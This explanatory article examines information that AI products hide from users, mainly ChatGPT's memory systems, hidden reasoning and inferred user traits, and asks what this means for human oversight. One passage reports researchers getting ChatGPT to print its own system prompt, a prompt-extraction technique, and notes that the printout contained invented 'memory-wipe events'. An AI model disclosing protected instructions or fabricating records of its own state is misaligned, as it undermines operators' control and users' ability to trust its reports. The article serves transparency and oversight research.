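# What AI products hide from their users, and how it affects oversight

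## What is hidden and what supervision needs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks for people who see only part of what goes into the result. Before a reply appears, the product may add facts about the user from earlier conversations, put the provider's instructions ahead of the user's message, choose a model, call a search engine and generate pages of intermediate reasoning. The term *hidden state* covers information of this sort: information that affects a product's output or actions and that the user cannot see, or can see only in part. (Engineers also use the term, more narrowly, for the internal numbers of a neural network.)

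Hidden state matters because people are supposed to supervise these products. Supervision means checking how a system works and what it does, and being able to correct or stop it. The alternative is performance-based trust, which means relying on a system because of its visible results rather than on knowledge of how it works or whom it serves. Whether concealment moves people from supervision to performance-based trust is an open question.

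### A request for a restaurant

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT, "What are some good restaurants near me?" According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the product estimates the user's location from their IP address and may turn the question into the query "top restaurants San Francisco". If memory is on and the user once mentioned being vegan, the query may become "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". ChatGPT can send the query to an outside search company, look at the first results and then send narrower queries to other companies. It does not share the user's IP address or account details with them.

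The user gets a list of restaurants, usually with links and sometimes with a map. Several things shaped that list and do not appear in it, or appear only in part:

- the estimated location, which a VPN can throw off
- any stored memories that went into the query
- the wording of the queries, and which companies received them
- the tools available for this request (in autumn 2026, ChatGPT can look up free tables only on certain consumer plans and only with two of its models)
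- the instructions that the provider gave the model ahead of the question
- the model's reasoning about which places to include
- how likely the list is to be wrong or out of date.

Most of this helps. A vegan in San Francisco, for example, wants vegan restaurants in San Francisco. But it causes problems when an input is wrong. Someone who gave up veganism last year gets a narrower list and may see no sign that it was narrowed.

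### Kinds of hidden state

The same kinds of information turn up, in different mixtures, across assistants and agents.

| Hidden state | Where it sits | Can the provider read it? | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory: information about the user that the product keeps for later conversations | The provider's servers, as saved items, past chats and a summary of them | Yes | In ChatGPT, a summary that may omit details, and sources under some answers |
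| Inferred trait: a characteristic that the system attributes to the user without having been told it | In stored memory, if the system writes it down; otherwise only in the model's internal numbers | Written traits, yes; the rest only in part, with research methods | Some of the written traits, through the memory summary |
| Location and search queries | The provider's search software and outside search companies | Yes | Results, links and location settings |
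| System prompt: instructions from the provider or an operator | Text that goes to the model ahead of the user's message | Yes | Usually nothing within the conversation |
| Tools: functions the model can call, such as web search or access to email | A list that goes to the model with the request | Yes | Often a menu of some of them |
| Model in use, and the router (software that decides which model answers) | The provider's servers | Yes | Often a product or model name |
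| Reasoning behind an answer | Text that the model generates before the answer | Yes | For OpenAI's hosted models, a summary at most |
| Chance that the answer is wrong | No single place; the model's internal probabilities bear on it | Only as an average over questions with known answers | General warnings |

Providers conceal some of this on purpose. The clearest example is reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, states that the company does not expose the raw reasoning. Developers still pay for it. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill) are reasoning that the developer cannot read. Developers can keep the reasoning and send it back with the next request, but only in encrypted form.

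Hiding a model's raw reasoning is not technically necessary. Software that runs gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, can return the raw reasoning with each response, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how. The same document says that OpenAI will not offer this for now with the models it hosts itself. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason.

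ChatGPT shows users a summary of what it remembers about them. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a product announcement from June 2026, describes a system that works in the background, drawing on many past conversations and picking up preferences that the user only implied. It puts the highlights on a summary page. According to *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for the feature, that page may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources that the product does not list individually. The sources listed under an answer may also be incomplete. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, a press account of the change, describes the new record as harder to audit than the old list of notes. Users can correct an error that appears in the summary, but they can discover one that the summary omits only by asking the model what it remembers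 and trusting the reply.

Other information is available to users who know where to look. ChatGPT's location permissions are under Settings > Data controls > Location, and its memory controls are under Settings > Personalization > Memory. To remove a fact, the user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat that first contained it, then check the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), stored files and connected apps. OpenAI also states that turning memory off does not stop limited uses of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. Users who never open the help page will not learn any of this from ChatGPT's answer to a question about restaurants.

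Other information can't simply be looked up, even by the provider. A language model computes each word using large arrays of numbers called activations. The provider can record all of them and still be unable to read them like a memory entry. Researchers have had partial success in extracting some features from them. The model may treat a user as a beginner without this being written down anywhere. The provider also can't look up the chance that a particular answer is wrong. It can measure how often a model fails on a test, but that average doesn't show whether a particular restaurant is still in business.

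These differences affect which remedies can work. A provider could already publish raw reasoning, and a designer could move a buried setting next to the answer. But a company cannot disclose a readable account of its model's activations if it does not have one, even if a rule requires it.

### The used-car problem

Information asymmetry means that one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows what this can do to a market through the example of used cars. People who buy a new car do not know whether it is good or bad (a "lemon"), but after driving it for a while they have a fair idea. Used-car buyers do not have that knowledge and cannot tell good cars from lemons, so both sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owner of a good car, who keeps it. The cars still for sale are then worse on average, so buyers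 will pay less for them, and more owners of better cars decide not to sell.

Akerlof adds a small model in which trade stops altogether. The quality of the cars, x, ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 3x/2, so every car ought to change hands. At a price p, however, owners offer only cars whose quality is below p, and the average quality of those is p/2. A buyer who cannot tell them apart expects a car worth 3/2 × p/2 = 3p/4, which is less than the price. Raising the price brings out better cars, but their expected value to a buyer stays below the price, so nothing sells. Trade stops because owners know more than buyers, and uncertainty alone would not stop it. If both sides knew the quality, or had the same rough idea of it, the cars would sell, with an average gain of half a unit per car if buyers had enough money to buy them all.

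The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in its background paper on that year's economics prize, credits Akerlof and his fellow laureates with transforming how economists think about markets. Akerlof's argument applies fairly well to AI products, though AI users are in one respect worse off than car buyers, who learn about a car's quality by driving it. In the introduction to *When Life Gives You AI*, which reports an experiment on a simulated market of good and bad AI systems, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) note that users often cannot verify quality before or after use. Someone who takes an assistant's advice on insurance, for example, may never find out that a cheaper policy existed.

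This weakens the remedies Akerlof lists. Guarantees shift the risk to the seller, but the customer has to know there is something to claim for. Brand names let customers retaliate by not buying again, but only if they notice the poor quality. Licensing does better here because someone other than the customer does the inspecting.

Taken alone, Akerlof's argument also wrongly predicts that people will be too wary of AI products, because his buyers know that they know less than the seller and protect themselves by offering less or walking away. Explaining how hidden information leads to too much trust requires an account of what people base their judgments on when they cannot look inside a product.

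### Three bases of trust

Such an account exists in research on pilots, ships' crews and factory operators, which Lee and See (2004) reviewed in *Trust in Automation*. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that depends on trust, but also on workload and self-confidence. They write that trust takes over from supervision "when direct observation becomes impractical".

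People need to trust an automated system in proportion to what it can do, but they can trust it too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit.

Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into three categories, which Lee and another colleague developed in 1992. Performance is what the system does, including how reliably, predictably and ably it has met the user's goals so far. Process is how the system operates and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. In trust between people, purpose corresponds to believing that the other person has goodwill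 and no motive to lie.

A diner who has eaten well on ChatGPT's advice knows something about its performance. To judge its process, the diner would need to know the search query and which memories went into it. Purpose is the hardest to check. OpenAI states that ChatGPT ranks search results by factors intended to help users find relevant and reliable information, but the diner cannot test that from the list of restaurants.

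People also reason from one heading to another. After seeing a system succeed, they infer that its methods are sound. If they understand its methods, they can predict how it will do in a new case. Lee and See read the research as showing that trust with several bases can be quite stable, while trust with a single basis can be fragile. Trust based on understanding another's motives holds up better than trust based on reliability alone.

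Memories, tools, reasoning and the choice of model are part of process. A system prompt is also part of process, and often of purpose, because a provider or operator uses it to write down what it wants from the exchange. This suggests the hypothesis that when a product hides process and purpose, its users can judge it only by performance, which in practice means by whether the results look right.

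The hypothesis could be false even if every part of the description is correct, because users might not look at any of the information even if all of it were visible. Lee and See warn that making information available is not enough to ensure appropriate trust, because people must also be able to take it in.

### When a check is worth the trouble

Cost also comes into it. The following figures are an illustration, not data. A user asks an assistant which home insurance policy to buy. If the recommendation is wrong, the user will pay $200 more over the year than necessary. Let p be the chance of an error as the user perceives it, L the loss, d the chance that a check finds the error, and c the cost of checking. Assume that finding the error avoids the whole loss. A check then saves p × L × d on average, and the user should make it when

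p × L × d > c.

Suppose p = 5%, L = $200 and c = $4, the value of a few minutes' work. If the assistant shows what it assumed about the house and which policies it compared, an error is fairly easy to spot. With d = 0.8, the check is worth $8, twice what it costs. When the assistant shows only its recommendation, the user can do little more than judge whether it sounds right. With d = 0.2, the check is worth only $2, so skipping it is sensible. For these values of p, L and c, the check is worth less than it costs whenever d is below 0.4.

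If the assistant shows everything again but has a good record, the user lowers p to 2%. Even at d = 0.8, the check is then worth only $3.20, which is again less than it costs.

| Perceived chance of error (p) | Chance that a check finds it (d) | Worth of a check when L = $200 | Loss above which a $4 check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 | $8.00 | $100 |
| 5% | 0.2 | $2.00 | $400 |
| 2% | 0.8 | $3.20 | $250 |
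| 2% | 0.2 | $0.80 | $1,000 |

Either concealment or past success can therefore lead a user to stop checking, and someone who sees only that the user has stopped cannot tell which was the cause. Stopping can be reasonable in either case. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users, who described a similar but informal calculation. They checked more carefully when the work mattered, and less carefully once the system had done well for a time.

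"Reasonable" here means reasonable given what the user can see, and p is only the user's estimate. Concealment can distort that estimate too. Suppose the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, and a diligent user checks every answer but finds only one error in five. That user will see errors in 1% of the answers and count the other 4% as successes. The good record that seems to justify stopping the checks is then partly a result of weak checks. The user discovers some errors later and can correct the estimate, as when a recommended restaurant turns out to have closed, but may never learn that a recommended insurance policy was overpriced.

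### What would show a shift

Help pages and developer guides can establish that users do not see certain things, but they are not evidence that anyone behaves differently as a result. Testing for a change in behavior requires observing people, and the choice of what to measure matters a good deal.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three forms of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, which the researchers measured by asking participants to rate their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight is the checking that an observer can record, which in their programming tasks included inspecting the code, rereading the requirements, running tests and questioning the AI agent. Effective oversight is whether the person found and fixed the problem. The three do not always match, and participants who missed a defect were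 often highly confident in the result.

Stated trust has the same weakness. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. If users say in a survey that they trust an assistant highly, we therefore learn little about whether they check its work or overrely on it, which means accepting a wrong output or action.

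A proper test of whether concealment weakens supervision would give two groups the same assistant and the same answers, with the same planted errors, but show only one group the memories, tools or reasoning behind each answer. The experimenters would count how often people checked the answers and how many errors they caught. If the group that saw less also checked less and caught fewer errors, concealment would have reduced supervision. If it checked as often but caught fewer errors, concealment would have made the checks less effective. If the groups did not differ on either measure, seeing the details would have made no difference to supervision, though there might be other reasons to show them.

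The experimenters would also need to vary the assistant's record of accuracy, because real products may become more reliable and less open at the same time. Half of each group could first see a run of correct answers, and the other half a few obvious mistakes. If the correct answers reduced people's checking by the same amount whether or not they could see the hidden state, the drop would be due to past success rather than concealment.

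## ChatGPT's stored memories

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. When ChatGPT seems to remember a user, OpenAI's software has saved text about that person and given it to the model with the new question. Starting in 2024, the model wrote short notes, which users could read and delete one at a time. In April 2025 OpenAI added a profile, drawn from past chats, that users could not open. Since June 2026 a background process has kept the record up to date, and users see a summary of it.

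### Saved memories (2024)

OpenAI began testing memory with a small group of users in February 2024. Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about language models, found out how it worked by prompting ChatGPT. The system prompt described a tool named "bio", which worked like this:

1. The user mentions something about themselves, such as the city they live in.
2. The model writes a sentence about it and addresses that message to "bio" instead of to the user.
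3. OpenAI's software saves the sentence.
4. At the start of each later conversation, the software adds the saved sentences to the system prompt, in a part headed "Model Set Context", and the model reads them along with its other instructions.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger describes the format of ChatGPT's stored memories in *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a 2025 post on the blog Embrace The Red. Each memory has a number, a date and a sentence such as "The user lives in Seattle."

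Users could see most of what ChatGPT's memory feature did. The settings page listed every saved note and let users delete it. From September 2024, the chat also showed "Memory updated" whenever the model saved something, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). However, ChatGPT did not ask before saving a note, and deleting a chat did not delete the notes saved from it.

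OpenAI has given two explanations of what made the model save a note. The 2024 announcement told users that they could ask ChatGPT to remember something or "let it pick up details itself". In its example, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for a birthday card. Two years later, when introducing a replacement, OpenAI said the notes depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. Data from real user accounts, discussed below, fit the 2024 explanation better.

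### A profile drawn from past chats (2025)

On 10 April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as the saved notes. Paying customers got this first, and a lighter version reached free accounts in June. OpenAI did not publish the details of how it worked, so Rehberger got ChatGPT to print its own system prompt. Below the saved notes he found several new parts:

- assumptions about how the user likes answers to look
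- topics from past conversations, going back to 2023 in his case
- facts about the user, such as name, profession and city
- about 40 recent chats, with everything the user had typed and none of ChatGPT's replies
- usage data, including the device, the age of the account and the average length of a message.

A printout of this kind is imperfect evidence, because a model can make up part of the text it is supposed to copy. Rehberger's printout listed three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened. He repeated his tests on a second account and thought the overall picture was probably close to the truth. He also asked ChatGPT three times about one-off topics from roughly a year earlier, and its answers showed no sign of those conversations. He concluded that it was working from a profile prepared in advance and could not search the old chats.

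Users could turn the feature off, but they could not read or correct the profile without tricks like Rehberger's. ChatGPT could also change the profile without their input. OpenAI told users at the time that details from past chats might change as ChatGPT updated what was helpful to remember, and advised them to use saved memories for anything they always wanted it to keep.

In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) described how this profile affected his own work. He uploaded a photo of his dog and asked ChatGPT to dress her in a pelican costume. ChatGPT also added a large sign in the background that read "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that it suited the setting of the photo and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. The profile also spoiled his test of whether a model could work out where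 a photo was taken. He realised that the model could have got the answer from his earlier chats, so he had to start again.

He objects to losing control over what the model sees. Getting good results from a language model depends on knowing what text it has been given, and he could browse the old notes whenever he liked, but not the profile. When he extracted his own profile, he found it extremely detailed and admitted it was rather well edited, though its usage data wrongly listed him as active on 8 of the last 7 days.

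Willison, who calls himself a power user, ran into this problem while experimenting with photographs, but it also affects a check that ordinary users may make. Someone who doubts an answer may open a new chat, ask again, and feel reassured if the two answers agree. If ChatGPT receives the same profile before both questions, the answers are not independent, and a mistake in the profile can produce the same error twice.

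Willison proposed keeping memory within separate projects, so that his jokes about pelicans would stay out of his work. OpenAI released a similar option in August 2025.

### "Dreaming" (2026)

The 2025 profile was the first version of "dreaming", OpenAI's background process for writing memory. It supplemented the saved notes because it was not good enough to replace them. The version OpenAI announced in June 2026 is meant to work without them. OpenAI released it first to paying users in the United States, starting on 4 June, and later to other countries and plans, according to *Neue Memory-Funktion*, a report from the Austrian news site Kosmo. Some users can still switch back to the saved notes.

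The process updates what it has stored about the user as time passes. For example, after a trip to Singapore, it rewrites an entry about the upcoming July trip to record that the user went in July 2026. The memories are written in prose under headings such as work, hobbies and travel.

OpenAI argues for automatic memory on the grounds that lists of notes are incomplete and go out of date. People seldom tell software what to remember, and an old note stays on the list until somebody deletes it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has returned to California asks for a takeaway that is still open, and ChatGPT, relying on stale memory, recommends restaurants in Singapore. This is a serious argument, because a list that users can inspect does little good if no one keeps it current, and an automatic record could contain fewer errors even though it is harder to read.

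Automatic memory also saves users work. OpenAI's announcement compares two answers to a question about flash equipment for underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to find out which parts fit together. With memory, it recommends a specific product for the user's camera and housing. The second answer begins by naming the equipment it is based on, so a user who had sold the camera would notice the mistake at once. OpenAI's description doesn't guarantee that every personalised answer will begin this way.

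OpenAI supports its case with scores from its own tests, reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. ChatGPT recalled the right facts 41.5% of the time with the 2024 design, 67.9% with the 2025 design and 82.8% with the new one. Its score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. On questions whose answers change over time, its score rose from 52.2% with the 2025 design to 75.1% with the new one.

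These gains are large and useful, although the newest design still failed on about one fact in six. But they don't measure whether users can inspect the memory. In the recall test, a reply gets credit for correctly using a relevant fact, so a system could score 100% while showing its users none of what it remembers. OpenAI also doesn't describe a test that would count unwanted details like the Half Moon Bay sign, which was true and up to date.

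### What users can see now

Users can now check the memory summary and Sources, a list shown under some answers, though either may be incomplete. OpenAI added Sources in May 2026, which partly addresses Willison's complaint. The list can include past chats, saved memories, files and emails. Depending on the item, the user can open it, correct it, delete it or mark it as irrelevant. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), says, for example, that ChatGPT may search and use a number of past chats but show only some of the most relevant ones, so the list could omit an old chat that contributed to a mistake. Sources also disappear when a user shares a conversation by link. This protects the user's privacy, but the recipient may not realise that ChatGPT tailored the answer to someone else.

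Neither view shows how much memory affected an answer. Users can get some idea by opening a temporary chat, choosing the unpersonalised setting and asking the same question. They cannot change the setting once the chat begins. The comparison is rough because a model can word its answer differently each time, but if the restaurants are no longer all vegan, memory is fairly clearly the cause.

### Deleting one fact

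Suppose a user told ChatGPT in March that he was looking for a new job, but has since decided to keep his current one. His job search is now recorded in three places: the March chat, a saved memory, and emails with a recruiter in the Gmail account he connected to ChatGPT. OpenAI provides a control for each, but none of them removes the information from the other two places.

| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
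|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the job search less | The chat, the saved memory and the emails |
| Deletes the March chat | The chat goes | The saved memory and the emails |
| Deletes the saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that entry | The chat and the emails; OpenAI may keep a log of the entry for up to 30 days |
| Disconnects Gmail | ChatGPT can no longer read the emails | The chat, the saved memory and any other chats that already used the emails |
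| Turns Memory off | ChatGPT stops using memory to personalise answers | His past chats, from which ChatGPT may create new memories if he turns Memory on again |

To remove the fact completely, he therefore has to clear every place that holds it, including archived chats and any other chats in which ChatGPT drew on the emails. Willison concluded in 2025 that archiving a conversation kept it from influencing later ones, but OpenAI's current help page lists archived chats among the places to clear. Deletions also need some time to take effect everywhere.

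He can't be sure that it worked, even if the summary no longer mentions the job search. He could ask ChatGPT about the job search, but in a regular chat the question would put it back into his history. A temporary chat with personalisation switched on avoids this, because it can use existing memories but doesn't create new ones. If ChatGPT's answer there shows no trace of the job search, that is some evidence that the fact is gone, but not proof.

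A user who wants to remove a single fact and knows where it is can manage all this. It is much harder when ChatGPT stored the fact without the user noticing, which seems to be the usual case.

### What ChatGPT wrote down about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined ChatGPT's memories using data from 80 regular users, most of them in the United States and Europe. The users had obtained copies of their data through the right of access in European data protection law and donated them to research. The researchers searched the files for records of the "bio" tool and found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 users.

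They then searched the message before each entry for terms such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget", which would suggest that the user had asked for the entry. Only 84 entries, about 4%, followed such a request. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. The search would miss some requests, such as "from now on, call me Sam", and could wrongly count other messages, such as a remark about a song title that someone can't remember. But even if it had missed two requests for every one it found, the share would still be only about 12%.

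By then, ChatGPT displayed a notice when it updated its memory, so this finding does not mean that it saved the entries in secret. It means that users influenced the record mainly through what they happened to mention, rather than by deciding what to save.

The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the entries, and it found psychological content in 52% of them. This category includes feelings; one entry, for example, describes a user who is lonely despite having friends and family. Desires were by far the largest group, and the researchers define them broadly enough to include ordinary preferences, so the 52% is not a count of intimate disclosures.

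GPT-4o also classified 28% of the entries as containing personal data in the legal sense, and 7% as containing data from specially protected categories such as health. About 35% of participants had health information in their stored memories. In 2024, OpenAI announced that it was steering ChatGPT away from saving health details unless users asked it to. According to its current help page, sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

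Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand and agreed with the model 93% of the time on psychological content but only 74% on personal data, so the 28% and 7% figures are rougher.

#### How accurate the entries were

The researchers report that 84% of the memories are grounded directly in what users wrote. They measured this by word overlap, the share of the words in a memory that also occur in a comparison text. The figure depends heavily on which comparison text they used.

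| Text that the researchers compared with the memory | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| The message that triggered the memory | 47% |
| That message and the user's earlier messages in the conversation | 63% |
| The same, plus earlier memories from the conversation | 70% |
| The same, plus memories from all the user's past conversations | 84% |

The comparison text for the last two rows includes sentences that ChatGPT wrote itself, which can raise a memory's score without making the memory better founded. One participant asked, "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Of the three words in that memory, only "Nirvana" appears in the request. If the comparison text also included an older entry that reads "User likes hiking," all three words would match, even though that entry is not evidence of the user's taste in music.

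In a second, more informative test, the researchers asked GPT-4o to judge whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported, and 4% as unsupported. The Nirvana entry was among the weakly supported memories. People often ask for bands like one they enjoy, but they also ask on behalf of a friend or for a party.

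That leaves 9% of entries with little or no support, or about 185 of the 2,050, an average of nearly three for each of the 65 people. Some of these were probably correct, because ChatGPT had taken the information from an uploaded file that GPT-4o did not have. In one case, it saved a user's name after the user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter. The test also misses statements that have since become false, because it only compares a memory with what the user wrote. OpenAI says saved memories tend to fail in this way.

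Dash and colleagues also built a tool that warns users what ChatGPT might save from a message before they send it, and suggests less personal wording. For example, it rewords "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" as a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. In a test on about 36 messages, the researchers judged at least 87% of the reworded versions to be as useful as the originals. The tool lets people limit what goes into the memory, but they have to look over each message first.

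The participants were volunteers from a paid research platform, and the researchers caution that they may not represent users worldwide. More importantly, all the entries came from the "bio" tool, so the study describes the design that was easiest to inspect. Even in that design, users had asked for hardly any of what ChatGPT kept. The 9% may not hold for the 2026 system, which could be better because it revises old material, or worse because it infers more. Outsiders would need the full text of its memories to find out, which the summary page does not provide. Assumptions that a model makes about a user during a conversation but doesn't write down are a separate problem.

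### What users believe memory is

People can look for a wrong memory only if they know there is one. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 Chinese users about how they thought memory worked, with ChatGPT as the main example. Their answers were of four kinds.

Some participants believed that memory lasts only as long as one chat window. Others thought the company trains the model on their conversations, so that what they type becomes part of its general knowledge. A few described a system that summarises conversations and stores the important points separately, which is close to what ChatGPT does. Many said they did not know how it worked, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

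These beliefs lead to different mistakes. Someone who thinks that memory ends with the chat will open a new one to get a fresh start, and will not look in the settings when an old assumption turns up again. That person may also share more than they otherwise would. Someone who thinks that every message trains the model may expect deletion to be useless. (OpenAI may in fact use chats from personal accounts for training, but that has its own setting and is separate from memory.)

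Several participants had already seen ChatGPT use memories where they didn't belong. One found that his earlier questions about combustion kept appearing in material for unrelated courses. Another could not get ChatGPT to stop modifying his code according to his first request, so he gave up and started over. A third complained that ChatGPT announced when it had updated a memory but never indicated which memories it was using. This participant had turned the memory feature on but had never opened the page for managing it.

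The participants were all between 19 and 27 and mostly well educated, so the interviews can't show how common each belief is. The general public probably knows less. The interviews also took place before OpenAI introduced Sources, which now gives users some of the information the third participant wanted, but won't help people who, like that participant, don't open the page.

### Does seeing a memory lead people to check it?

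Other companies have shown users more when their products use memory. In 2025 Willison compared ChatGPT with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Claude retrieved earlier conversations through tool calls visible in the chat, so he could see when it consulted his history and what it looked up. ChatGPT at that time inserted details from past conversations at the start of a chat, whether or not the question called for them, so Willison preferred Claude's approach. The comparison shows that a product can let users see when it draws on past conversations, though Claude's memory may work differently today.

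Willison reads this kind of record for a living, so his preference does not show that other users pay attention to it. A list of the memories behind an answer makes an outdated memory easier to spot, but it could also discourage checking if people take the list's presence as a sign that the answer is well founded and do not open it.

None of the research on ChatGPT's memory described above measured whether people who could see a memory checked more answers or caught more errors. Dash and colleagues studied the content of memories, and Zhang and colleagues studied beliefs and complaints. OpenAI could have tested this in May 2026, when Sources reached the web version of ChatGPT before the phone app, by comparing how often the same people questioned or corrected personalised answers with and without Sources. OpenAI reported no such comparison in its launch announcement.

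## What chatbots infer about their users

A chatbot can adapt its answers to a user without storing anything about them. In one study, a man who hadn't mentioned his gender asked a chatbot what to wear to a friend's birthday party, and it kept suggesting dresses. The chatbot had no stored memory for him to correct, so anything it had inferred about him existed only in the model's activations, its internal numbers.

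He could still see the likely reason, because he was testing TalkTuner, a prototype that displayed the chatbot's apparent guesses about him beside the conversation. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, describe how they built it and what users thought of it. They used LLaMa2Chat-13B, a Meta model that is now several generations old, because they needed to be able to read and change the model's activations.

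### Reading a trait from activations

TalkTuner covered age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The researchers read these traits with probes, small classifiers that predict something about the user from the model's activations. They built the probes in four steps:

1. They had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations in which the user had an assigned trait, because they could find no suitable collection of real ones. The prompt for a male user included an instruction to make sure the conversation reflected the user's gender.
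2. They added a phrase such as "I think the gender of this user is" to each conversation and recorded the activations at the end of it. Each layer of the model (a stage of its processing) gave them 5,120 numbers.
3. They trained a separate probe for each category, such as one that tells adolescents from everyone else.
4. They tested the probes on the fifth of the conversations that they had kept out of training.

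The probe multiplies each activation in the list x by a weight from the list θ, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(θ · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the weights until p is high for conversations in the category and low for the rest.

At the layers where they worked best, the probes were 94% to 98% accurate, depending on the trait. Probes trained without the added phrase, on the activations at the end of the user's last message, were still 91% to 96% accurate, so the high accuracy was not just a result of the phrase prompting the model to make a guess it would not otherwise have made.

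### Changing the trait to change the answer

A probe's weights also define a direction in the activations. Moving the activations along the direction for "female" makes them more like those the model produces in conversations with women. Researchers call this steering. While the model writes its answer, they replace its activations x with x + Nv, where v is the direction and N sets how far the activations move.

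For each trait, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, once steered towards one group and once towards a contrasting group. GPT-4 then had to match each answer to its group, which it could do about half the time by guessing. The table gives results for the probes trained without the added phrase, which worked better for steering.

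| Trait | Accuracy of probes with the added phrase | Accuracy of probes without it | Steering success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 97% |

Some of the changes affected the information in the answers as well as their tone. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it towards treating the user as having low socioeconomic status, it said that no direct flights were available. A user who received only the second answer would have no reason to suspect that it depended on a guess about their income.

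### The dashboard

TalkTuner put these probes behind an ordinary chat window. A panel on the left listed the four traits, each with the leading category and a percentage. All four began as "unknown" and changed during the conversation. Users could open a trait to see the other categories.

Users could also overrule a guess. If the panel showed "female" for a male user, he could point at the bar for "male" and click a green arrow, which set it to 100% and marked it "Pinned". The software then steered the model towards "male", regenerated the last answer and labelled it as changed. A second arrow set a category to 0%. Switching off the pin returned control to the model.

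Pinning a trait corrected the record and also produced a second answer to the same question, so the user could compare the two answers and see what difference the trait made.

### What 19 people did with it

The researchers recruited 11 women and 8 men, nearly all students or researchers, and asked them to think aloud while getting advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Each person used three versions of the chatbot: one plain, one with the panel, and one with both the panel and the controls.

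Several participants had not known that a chatbot might build a model of them. Seven said the product was more transparent with the panel. On a seven-point scale, participants' desire to see the user model averaged 6.1, and their desire to use the controls averaged 6.0. They valued the controls most when the panel showed a wrong guess.

Nearly half of the participants found biased answers. One requested a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives, set socioeconomic status towards "low", and got an eight-day itinerary. Three found that the chatbot gave longer or more detailed answers when they pinned gender to "male". Another participant, a woman who got better answers after pinning "male", said it made her sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile".

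Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the displayed profile was right, and a correct profile raised it. Trust fell when participants discovered stereotyped answers. That drop is a sound basis for supervision, because those participants had learned something about how the system produced its answers. The increase is more doubtful, because a chatbot that correctly identifies a user as a young woman with a degree can still be wrong about flights to Hawaii.

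The study suggests that people can detect bias with such a tool, but it does not measure how much the tool helps. The researchers did not plant errors and count how many of them participants caught with each version of the interface. Participants also seem to have detected much of the bias by pinning a trait and comparing answers, which a panel without controls would not allow. They were highly educated, mostly from science or technology, and the researchers had invited them to explore the tool. Ordinary users, such as someone planning a holiday, might never touch the controls.

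### What a probe does not prove

The text of a conversation may itself reveal a user's traits, so high accuracy on test conversations does not necessarily mean that the model has inferred them. For example, a user who mentions a retirement party and grandchildren is probably old, and a program that only counted words could learn to predict that.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes judging a probe's accuracy against a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best anyone could do with the whole input. If word counts identified a trait in 93% of conversations and the ceiling were 95%, a probe that scored 94% would show very little. Garg applied this test to four influential probing studies, on geography, the board game Othello, truth and user demographics. Some of their claims held up, but the input text largely explained others.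 Without a floor for comparison, TalkTuner's accuracies neither establish nor rule out that the chatbot had a user model. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose in deeper layers and took this as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. But deeper layers may just arrange the same information in a form that a simple probe can read more easily.

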